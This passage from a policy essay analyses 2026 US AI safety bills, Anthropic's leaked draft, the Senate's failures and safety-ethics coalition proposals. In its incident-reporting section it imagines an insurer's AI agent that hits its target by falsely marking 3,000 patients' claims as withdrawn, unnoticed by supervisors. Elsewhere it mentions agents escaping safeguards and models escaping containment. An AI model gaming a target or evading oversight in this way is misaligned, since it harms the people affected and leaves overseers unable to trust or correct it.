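3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
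4. The secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it after making new findings. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court, but until there is one it can bring only constitutional claims.

An order could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

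The same section would bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government already takes models down first and debates the matter later. The post cites the treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 and calls for a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

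### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. It defined catastrophe much as the FRONTIER Act does but made it harder to block a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model and present its own detailed case. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

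Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act, but instead of being licensed they would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that the evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly compliance audits, so the more important difference is that it would let the government take away an assessor's license.

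Anthropic's draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, while leaving states free to protect children. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. None of the reported provisions dealt with discrimination, employment or misinformation.

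Hashim found some parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. But the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules, which is a serious defect when the technology changes every few months.

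Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, as they do in workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety law lets a court act at once, without first notifying the employer, and that a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo.

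The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's position differ partly over which mistake is worse, suspending a safe model for several weeks or leaving a dangerous one in use during a legal dispute. The Act's approach is more convincing because its short provisional orders limit the harm from the first mistake. But Anthropic has reason to fear abuse, since a commerce secretary could use the power to punish a company that had displeased the president.

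Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. Calvin had said the draft made him "viscerally angry", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, attributed the promised revision to such criticism. The complaints came from the safety side, so that side was not simply following the company that spoke most about safety.

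The draft and earlier Senate talks involving Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar give some support to the capture argument, which predicts that companies that warn of extinction will resist outside power over their models. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a Punchbowl report, attributes a delay in those talks partly to Anthropic's objection to an ongoing injunction power for the Commerce Department. But a company trying to escape all accountability would not have asked for companies to disclose their risks publicly, as Anthropic did in the same talks, or for state liability law to be preserved, as it did in its own draft.

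Anthropic also seems to have departed from its stated position. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's proposed framework. At the end of November, its chief executive set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### Sanders's ban

Sanders's bill, unveiled on September 23, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, however careful its developer is. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let developers keep making more capable models unless one creates an imminent danger.

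This avoids having to prove that a disaster is close, which may be impossible until it is too late. But it makes the ban depend on how superintelligence is defined. Margaret Mitchell's complaint about the vague threshold in the 2023 pause letter applies even more to a permanent ban. Regulators can count the operations used in training, but there is no agreed test for when a model has become far more capable than people.

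A Cabinet department could be more useful to the ethics side than the ban, because it could also police present harms if Congress gave it that authority. It would also need a large budget and a Senate-confirmed secretary, and a president hostile to regulation could choose a secretary who would do little.

### The letter of September 16

The broadest alliance of the autumn formed around a letter to the Senate rather than a bill. On September 16, twenty organizations asked senators to include three minimum safeguards in any federal law on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the text, which described "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Its demands go further than either the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft:

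| Demand | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| The government, not companies, sets binding safety standards | Partly: the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for companies' frameworks | No |
| Independent evaluation is mandatory | Yes, with licensed assessors for the largest developers | Yes, but evaluators certify themselves |
| States may add stricter rules | Not on disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk | Not on frontier AI safety |

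About half of the signatories work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge represent consumers and the public interest, and Common Sense Media represents children. Common Cause and Issue One campaign on elections and government ethics, while the Institute for Family Studies represents social conservatives. The five individual signatories included Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly.

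Several of these groups had also defended laws on present harms. Consumer Reports, for example, had tried to save Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. These groups and safety groups could agree on measures without agreeing on the reasons for them, because both distrust companies that write their own rules. The letter's complaint that AI companies had released "products that endanger users" can apply both to a chatbot that harms a child and to a model that breaks into a computer.

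They also shared the demand on state law. In June, Roll Call quoted Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling preemption a "generational mistake" because it would make states' existing protections the most they could offer. The Alliance for Secure AI had praised the June draft's focus on loss of control but opposed the draft. Both organizations signed the September letter.

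Yet the letter does not mention most of the ethics side's agenda, including discrimination, misinformation, surveillance, copyright, working conditions and the environmental harm from data centers. Near the end, it lists whistleblower protections and safer chatbots for children as other measures that deserve attention, but does not include them in its minimum requirements.

The AI Now Institute and DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, did not sign. Neither did the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the American Civil Liberties Union or the NAACP. No labor unions signed, nor did any digital rights groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

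It is unclear from the letter whether its organizers invited these groups, so they may not have refused to sign. Gebru and AI Now may have stayed away because they have long objected to talk of existential risk, which appears in the letter's second paragraph. The Leadership Conference had already objected to the June draft's neglect of civil rights, and it may have seen little reason to sign a letter that didn't mention discrimination. Adding a sentence about discrimination might have brought in some civil-rights groups, but it might also have lost the support of the Institute for Family Studies or the attention of Republican senators.

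### The argument for using existing law

Some people on the left thought Congress did not need a new AI safety law. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws". Writing in The American Prospect a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, they called mass panic "the most hostile setting for sound public policy". They suspected that AI companies wanted a slowdown because their own spending was so high, and described the plans to coordinate it as a cartel.

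Several kinds of existing law could apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers, so it could treat a developer's advertising as deceptive if the developer promised reliable safeguards while knowing that its agents regularly escaped them. People whose systems an agent damages can sue for negligence. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell.

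These laws were in use that autumn, and applying them required no vote in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Anthropic had to describe its business risks when it filed to sell shares to the public, and it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

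Existing law can also deal with discrimination and fraud, which the new bills did not cover. Gebru's complaint that companies wanted self-regulation to avoid being "liable through existing laws" fits this view.

The usual reply is that most of these laws work after someone has been hurt. A negligence suit can compensate the owner of a hacked website, and fear of such suits may make a developer more careful, but a suit would be useless after an engineered pandemic. The FTC can use subpoenas to learn about past incidents, whereas a licensed assessor would examine a model while the developer could still change it. The coalition letter made a similar complaint, that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do.

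The effect of existing law also depends on who enforces it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, became a vice chair of the president's new AI task force in October, so the official investigating the companies also worked on a White House policy that favored self-policing. Competition law can also hinder safety. For example, the subscribers' class action in September challenged the companies' agreement to slow down.

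New legislation can weaken existing law. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except when willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An assessor that carelessly missed a clear danger could lose its license without owing the victims anything. Calvin similarly objected to Anthropic's draft because it would have taken away powers that state courts already had. Supporters of existing law are right to look for such provisions, but finding them is a better reason to change a bill than to do without outside evaluation.

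### What stopped the bills

The Senate's most promising effort stalled before there was a bill. Stan reported that its negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block models. By September 11, senators disagreed about how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Five days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut." By September 29, it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

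Other senators tried to move faster. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Others asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if nobody objects. A single objection blocks the request, so a failed request does not show how many senators oppose the bill.

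Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills in this way in September, according to Lau and colleagues. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had sought consent for the AI Emergency Button Act, which The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls a "kill switch" bill. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made the other request and promised to keep trying. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reports that the Senate did pass two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency.

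A bill on present harms failed in the same way. On September 30, Cruz blocked a bill by his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz had introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so he does not oppose every law on deepfakes. A rivalry between safety and ethics does not easily explain his objection, because senators could vote on Blackburn's bill without taking a position on extinction.

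The House also moved slowly on the FRONTIER Act. It sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action through early September. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

President Trump was the other obstacle, since any bill would have needed his signature or a congressional override of his veto. He dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, and on September 19 he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Ten days later he signed the voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

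The accord's written terms resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act, but it has no licensing system, fines or emergency orders. A company that doesn't want to go through with an audit can leave the accord.

The accord may still produce useful information, especially if the auditors publish their findings. It also gave opponents of legislation a reason to wait for the results, though there is no direct evidence that it changed any senator's mind. The coalition had warned in its letter two weeks earlier that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

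Critics who disliked talk of extinction could agree with that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's claim that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argued that his company, Anthropic, should not decide how to slow it. Karpf noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. This argument for public rules does not depend on whether Amodei is sincere or on how likely extinction is.

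A closer alliance between safety and ethics groups would probably not have passed any of these bills in 2026. The letter already had signatories from both left and right, and one senator could still block a request for unanimous consent. AI Now and the civil-rights groups had little influence over Trump or the Republicans who objected. The negotiators also disagreed about how strict to be, which an alliance would not have settled. It might have had more effect on a bill's content than on its passage, for instance by restoring the layoff disclosures or adding tests for bias.

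### The midterm elections and the next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, they will have at least 259 House seats, against at least 173 for Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate.

*US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined the two subjects and did not cover what voters wanted done about either. A more specific CBS exit poll found that substantial majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed a data center in their own community, and that these voters leaned toward Democratic candidates. Lawmakers could therefore learn more from the election about voters' views on data centers than about their views on extinction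 or discrimination.

Winning candidates combined these themes in their victory speeches. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, said, "I do not work for data centers." Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology leaders who "dig bunkers for themselves" while warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Ossoff treated the extinction warnings as a reason to resent powerful companies, which is close to how critics such as AI Now talk about the industry.

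The incoming majority's most definite plans are for investigations. Lau and colleagues list promised inquiries into AI companies, chip sales, data centers, surveillance, the industry's ties to the White House, and online platforms' effects on elections. Senator Ed Markey joked that Congress would need "to plant new forests" to print all the subpoenas. Most of these inquiries concern present harms or corporate power, although one into AI companies could easily cover the break-ins too.

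It is less clear who will write the legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee with the House, but he lost the Democratic leadership race to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer has not said whether he supports one. A special committee could consider both kinds of risk in one bill, while the existing committees would probably divide them.

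Committees may be limited more by time than by interest. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, which signed the September letter, told Hendrix that the limit on investigations would be "the number of days in the year". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology listed the government's collection of Americans' personal data as her first priority for oversight. A committee that spends the spring on data collection will have less time to examine frontier models, and vice versa. The distraction argument describes this kind of competition for attention, though in this case present harms may get attention first.

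Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. This favors bills with Republican sponsors, such as the FRONTIER Act. But a Democratic majority has more reason to listen to civil-rights groups and unions than the Republican one did. If these groups or unions oppose a new version of the bill because it doesn't address discrimination and work, the bill could lose votes it needs.

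States may act first. Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new governors and legislatures could copy the frontier AI laws of California and Illinois, or try again to pass the kind of anti-discrimination law that Colorado gave up. Either would give companies another reason to ask Congress for a single national standard.

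## Proposals for a common agenda

Since at least 2018, researchers have proposed that the safety and ethics sides work together on measures both want, even if they disagree with each other's reasons. The letter that twenty organizations sent to the Senate in September 2026 was a partial attempt at this. American states have enacted several of the proposed measures, but mostly in versions that cover catastrophic risk and leave out present harms.

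### How separate the researchers are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, first posted in December 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442.

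Roytburg and Miller labeled each paper by its keywords. They counted papers with only safety terms, such as "reward hacking", as pure safety, papers with only ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", as pure ethics, and papers with both as mixed. They labeled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined people in the same camp. They also reported that 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the camps.

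The 83.1 percent figure is hard to interpret because Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of these authors as mixed, and the calculation seems not to account for them. Their paper reports that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links stay within safety and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links stay within ethics. These figures give exactly 83.1 percent if every author is classed as either safety or ethics.

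Roytburg and Miller must have assigned mixed authors to one camp or the other, by a rule they do not state. Someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have written a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, since that paper would have to be both. If mixed authors had been dropped, every remaining link would therefore fall within a camp, and the result would be 100 percent.

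A person with six safety papers and four ethics papers may thus count as a safety author. The result then means that researchers mostly write with others who lean the same way, which is much weaker than the paper's statement that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused" on one field. It still suggests some separation, because random pairing would put only about half of collaborations within a camp. But part of that difference comes from the method, because two people who write a paper together both acquire its keywords and so are more likely to get the same label.

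The keywords are also a rough guide to what a paper is about. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keyword search on 225 papers they had labeled by hand, its false positive rate was 41.3 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, but keywords still decided whether each remaining paper counted as safety, ethics or mixed. The safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on biased hiring software could count as mixed because it mentions validation.

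Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, papers posted online before or instead of peer review. Safety researchers publish much of their work this way, which is why Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints in their comparison. Adding them to Roytburg and Miller's analysis could make the fields look either closer together or further apart.

In the paper's detailed results, the figure for bridging links refers to the top 5 percent of authors, ranked by number of co-authors, rather than 5 percent of papers. These authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two camps. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so the split does not explain most of the concentration. In many research networks, a few well-connected people link most of the others, and *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis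 of 200 safety papers, found a similar small group within AI safety alone.

The distances between the camps are also modest. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. Among pairs of ethics authors, the figure is only 15 percent, so by this measure an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

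Citations and mentions are better evidence of separation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never refer to the other field. But people can ignore each other's research and still support the same law, so neither study shows how hard it would be for the two sides to cooperate in politics.

Roytburg and Miller argue that the separation does affect policy. They say, for example, that major international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness. But the report they cite, the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, covered bias alongside loss of control.

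### From reconciliation to agreement on particulars

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) was an early call for cooperation. Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they were arguing with the wrong people, because the more important division was between researchers who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who develop it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could work together to change the norms of AI research, find technical ways to make any AI more beneficial, and improve policy.

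Baum was right that the two sides had common opponents, but he was describing a division among researchers. Since then, the strongest opponents of AI laws have been companies and trade associations, whose reasons are mainly commercial. Persuading computer scientists to care more about society would not have changed the California Chamber of Commerce's opposition to SB 1047.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that each side had selfish reasons to take an interest in the other's work. Policies and working relationships formed now could affect how well governments handle much more capable systems later. People dealing with immediate problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

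In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas doubted that the AI safety and AI ethics communities were as divided as they appeared. They proposed that the two cooperate on selected policies while continuing to disagree about other matters. They called this an incompletely theorized agreement, a term from constitutional law.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had introduced the idea to explain how courts work when judges disagree about fundamental principles. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995) argues that people in a legal dispute often agree on the result and on a narrow explanation for it, and that when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. For example, one judge may value free speech because it helps voters choose a government, and another because people have a right to express themselves. Both can rule that a city may not ban a particular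 march, without deciding which of them is right.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguished agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract phrases such as "equality under the law". Constitution writers need the abstract kind because they can adopt a phrase while disagreeing about what it requires.

AI policy includes agreements on broad terms and agreements on particular practices. European legislators agreed that developers must assess "systemic risk", but the two sides then fought over whether the term included discrimination. A rule that developers must report certain events within 72 hours is an agreement on a particular practice. Such specific rules are harder to negotiate, but they leave less to dispute afterward. Stix and Maas's proposal is therefore much more useful for specific rules than for shared slogans such as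 "responsible AI".

Stix and Maas looked for precedents in nanotechnology, recombinant DNA and missile defense. Nanotechnology had a split much like the one in AI. According to Baum, a mainstream majority of researchers wanted attention and funding for existing and near-term work, at the expense of a technology that might transform society later.

Biologists had more success agreeing on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they settled on ways to contain risky experiments. They managed this partly by leaving aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, so the agreement offered little to anyone mainly worried about those subjects.

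Opposition to missile defense brought together people with less in common. In the late 1960s, the US government planned to place nuclear-armed interceptor missiles near several cities. Some physicists opposed the plan because they thought the system would fail or accelerate the arms race, while many residents did not want warheads near their homes. The two groups could oppose the same project without sharing a theory of nuclear strategy. The government moved the sites away from the cities, and in 1972 signed a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting such defenses.

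Stix and Maas concede that such agreements have weaknesses. The underlying disagreement remains, so it can return when circumstances change. Suppose both sides support a rule that gives outside researchers access to AI models, and a new model then proves good at designing pathogens. Safety advocates might want to restrict access to a few vetted laboratories. Ethics advocates might object that this would leave the company and its chosen partners in control of the evidence. The rule would no longer satisfy both sides, and their different reasons for supporting it, which they had avoided discussing, would now matter.

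### One measure with two reasons

Incident reporting shows how such an agreement could work. Suppose a health insurer uses an AI agent to clear a backlog of claims. The agent finds it can close cases faster by marking them as withdrawn. It closes 3,000 claims that patients never withdrew, and a disproportionate share of them are written in Spanish. The insurer's staff take six weeks to notice.

Someone on the ethics side would want the insurer to report this because patients have lost money and may have gone without treatment. The report would help a regulator find the patients, check whether other insurers use the same product and decide who should pay. It would also reveal the effect on Spanish speakers, which no individual patient could detect.

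Someone on the safety side would be more interested in how the agent met its target, because nobody had authorized the method and the people supervising the agent did not notice it. A more capable agent with the same tendency could do far more damage if it were running a power grid. Evaluators would learn from the report what to test for in the next model.

The safety and ethics camps could both support the same incident reporting form. It would cover what happened, which model was involved, what the agent had access to, who was harmed, and how and when the company found out. Neither camp would have to accept the other's view of how likely extinction is or how much discrimination matters.

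Arnold and Toner (2024) argued in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground* that tracking AI incidents would reveal opportunities to act on present harms and also show how future, more powerful systems might fail. They wanted a public system like those in aviation and cybersecurity, backed by government money and powers of investigation.

The laws states have since passed cover much less. Under California's SB 53, reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Three thousand wrongly closed insurance claims would probably not qualify. Colorado's 2024 duty to report discrimination might have covered the effect on Spanish speakers, but the state has dropped that requirement.

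California's reports are not public either. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain them through a public-records request, and even the versions the governor and legislators see may omit what companies call trade secrets. The public will have to rely on the state's annual summaries, the first of which is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), though members of the public can submit their own reports under *SB 53* (California Legislature).

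Safety and ethics researchers also give public oversight unequal attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the few papers that try to combine the two fields' concerns. Public oversight, including audits and incident reports, came up in 13 of the 38 papers from safety but in only one of the 21 from ethics. The numbers are small, and ethics researchers have written a great deal about auditing elsewhere. Still, incident reporting may not be common ground yet, since ethics groups may want it to cover different things than safety groups do.

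### Whether the feud helps lobbyists

Arnold and Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology when they published their proposal in August 2024. They also argued for cooperation on political grounds, saying that both sides and the public agree that AI poses serious risks and needs regulation. By attacking each other, they wrote, "AI doomers and ethicists are helping clear the field for tech lobbyists." They pointed out that dozens of AI bills in Congress had made little progress, and that Senate forums had produced few concrete recommendations beyond more investment in the technology.

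The feud could help lobbyists in at least two ways. Advocates who spend time and money criticizing each other have less of both for passing a bill. Companies can also use one side's arguments against the other's proposals. Transformer gives the example of Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who wanted attention on current problems, such as detecting AI-generated content, instead of "speculative future risks". Arnold and Toner quote another technology executive who opposed regulating AI before there was "some meaningful harm that is actually happening".

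Industry's use of arguments from the feud is easier to document than any effort the feud wasted. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, used Representative Zoe Lofgren's complaint about neglected present harms to argue against SB 1047. But companies had other arguments, including cost, innovation and competition with China, and Congress often fails to pass technology laws even when their supporters are united. The bills that stalled in 2024 are therefore weak evidence that the feud blocked legislation.

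Arnold and Toner listed six measures that they thought both sides could support for their own reasons:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in government | Partly enacted | California's plan for a public computing cluster; government testing institutes that rely on companies' cooperation |
| Better ways to measure AI's risks | Voluntary | Tests and draft guidance from the US federal testing center |
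| Third-party audits | Enacted in Illinois, starting in 2028; voluntary under the White House accord | Yearly checks on the largest frontier developers |
| Incident tracking | Enacted | In force in California and the EU; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 |
| Disclosure | Enacted | Safety frameworks in California; training-data disclosures in California and the EU |
| Clear liability | Partly enacted | Colorado's rule for dividing fault in discrimination cases, from January 2027; otherwise mostly general law such as negligence |

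All six proposals are at least partly in place, and three are now largely law in at least one large jurisdiction. That is more progress than one would expect from Arnold and Toner's warning that regulation's supporters might be "swept aside". But it has come mostly from US states and the EU, because Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act.

Some entries are also weaker than their labels suggest. Arnold and Toner wanted higher public salaries, faster hiring and proper funding for agencies. California's computing cluster is a different kind of public capacity, and SB 53 only set up a consortium to plan it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). On disclosure, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but a vague explanation may be enough.

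Audits have made the most progress since 2024. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as part of a shift away from relying on developers' self-reporting. But Arnold and Toner also wanted a public body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. California's future registry of AI auditors is a small step toward that.

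Arnold and Toner argued that developers should be liable for damage caused by unreasonably risky systems. The new frontier laws do little to help victims recover their losses. Latham & Watkins notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, so a person harmed by a violation would have to sue under another law.

The larger problem is that the audits, incident reports and safety frameworks in the state frontier laws all concern catastrophic risk. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Training-data disclosures and Colorado's rule on fault do more for the ethics side. A safety advocate could see substantial progress in Arnold and Toner's list, but an ethics advocate could fairly reply that most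 of it served the safety side.

### Objections to a common agenda

This imbalance supports the objection that agreement on a procedure can hide disagreement about what it should cover. Suppose a legislature requires an independent audit of the model behind the insurer's agent. An auditor looking for discrimination would submit pairs of claims that differ only in the patient's name or language, and would ask the insurer for records of past decisions. An auditor looking for catastrophic risk would try to get instructions for a weapon from the model, and would observe how it behaves in an isolated computer system. The two audits require different skills and data, and a model could pass one and fail the other.

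Whoever decides what an auditor must examine settles much of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. If an ethics group in Illinois had campaigned for "independent audits" without specifying their subject, it would have got audits that did not examine discrimination.

Before endorsing a bill, the two sides could follow Sunstein's advice to move to something more specific by agreeing on a list of what auditors must test, including both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. The conflict would then emerge during the negotiations instead of after the vote. A longer list would make the audits more expensive and give more companies a reason to oppose the bill, so the two sides would have to decide whether gaining more supporters was worth that opposition.

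A narrow law can also be expanded later. Once a state has an office that receives incident reports, legislators can add a new kind of incident more easily than they could create the office. But they may not do so, and they can repeal a reporting duty, as Colorado did.

Some conflicts are technical, and a longer list would not remove them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a language model against marginalized groups. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests that require a model both to treat groups fairly and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Such tests would show where the two aims conflict. Someone would still have to decide how much unfairness to accept for a given gain in security, and people who support the tests for different reasons may disagree.

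Critics could also object that a broad alliance lends legitimacy to the companies it is meant to restrain. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI sees the three similar state laws as the basis for a national standard. If civil-rights groups also endorsed that standard, OpenAI could present it as complete, even though the standard would not cover discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of a related danger, that researchers may use the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing what they do.

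A company's support for a law does not prove that the law is weak. The Illinois law requires audits that California had dropped, and a company may accept them because it expects to pass or wants its competitors to face the same costs. Advocates can judge a measure by what it would force a company to do beyond its current practice. They can also support a measure without signing a joint statement with the company, since an incompletely theorized agreement requires only that people back the same rule.

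The objection that a coalition will drop its weaker partner's demands is harder to answer. A coalition under pressure tends to give up the demands that lose it the most votes. The September 2026 letter did not include discrimination among its minimum safeguards, and Illinois gave safety advocates the audits they wanted but took away cities' power to regulate AI. Ethics groups have reason to fear that they would build public support for a bill and then lose their own provisions in the final negotiations.

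The safety side can also be the weaker partner in a coalition. Baum expected that emphasizing near-term AI would be useful in practice because the public and policymakers were more interested in it. A coalition that followed this advice could end up with rules on chatbots and hiring software but none on loss of control.

Either side can protect itself by setting conditions in advance. An ethics group might announce that it will support a bill requiring federal audits of frontier models only if the bill leaves state civil-rights laws alone, and will oppose it otherwise. The two sides can also keep their demands in separate bills and support each other's, so that nobody can trade one demand away to save the other. California enacted its 2026 laws on automated firing and on gene synthesis as separate bills, although there is no sign that their supporters coordinated.

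Each bill can still fail on its own, and a group that sets conditions on its support has to be willing to see a useful bill defeated. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor cooperation on shared problems but accept that confrontation or working separately may be better where cooperation would weaken regulation.
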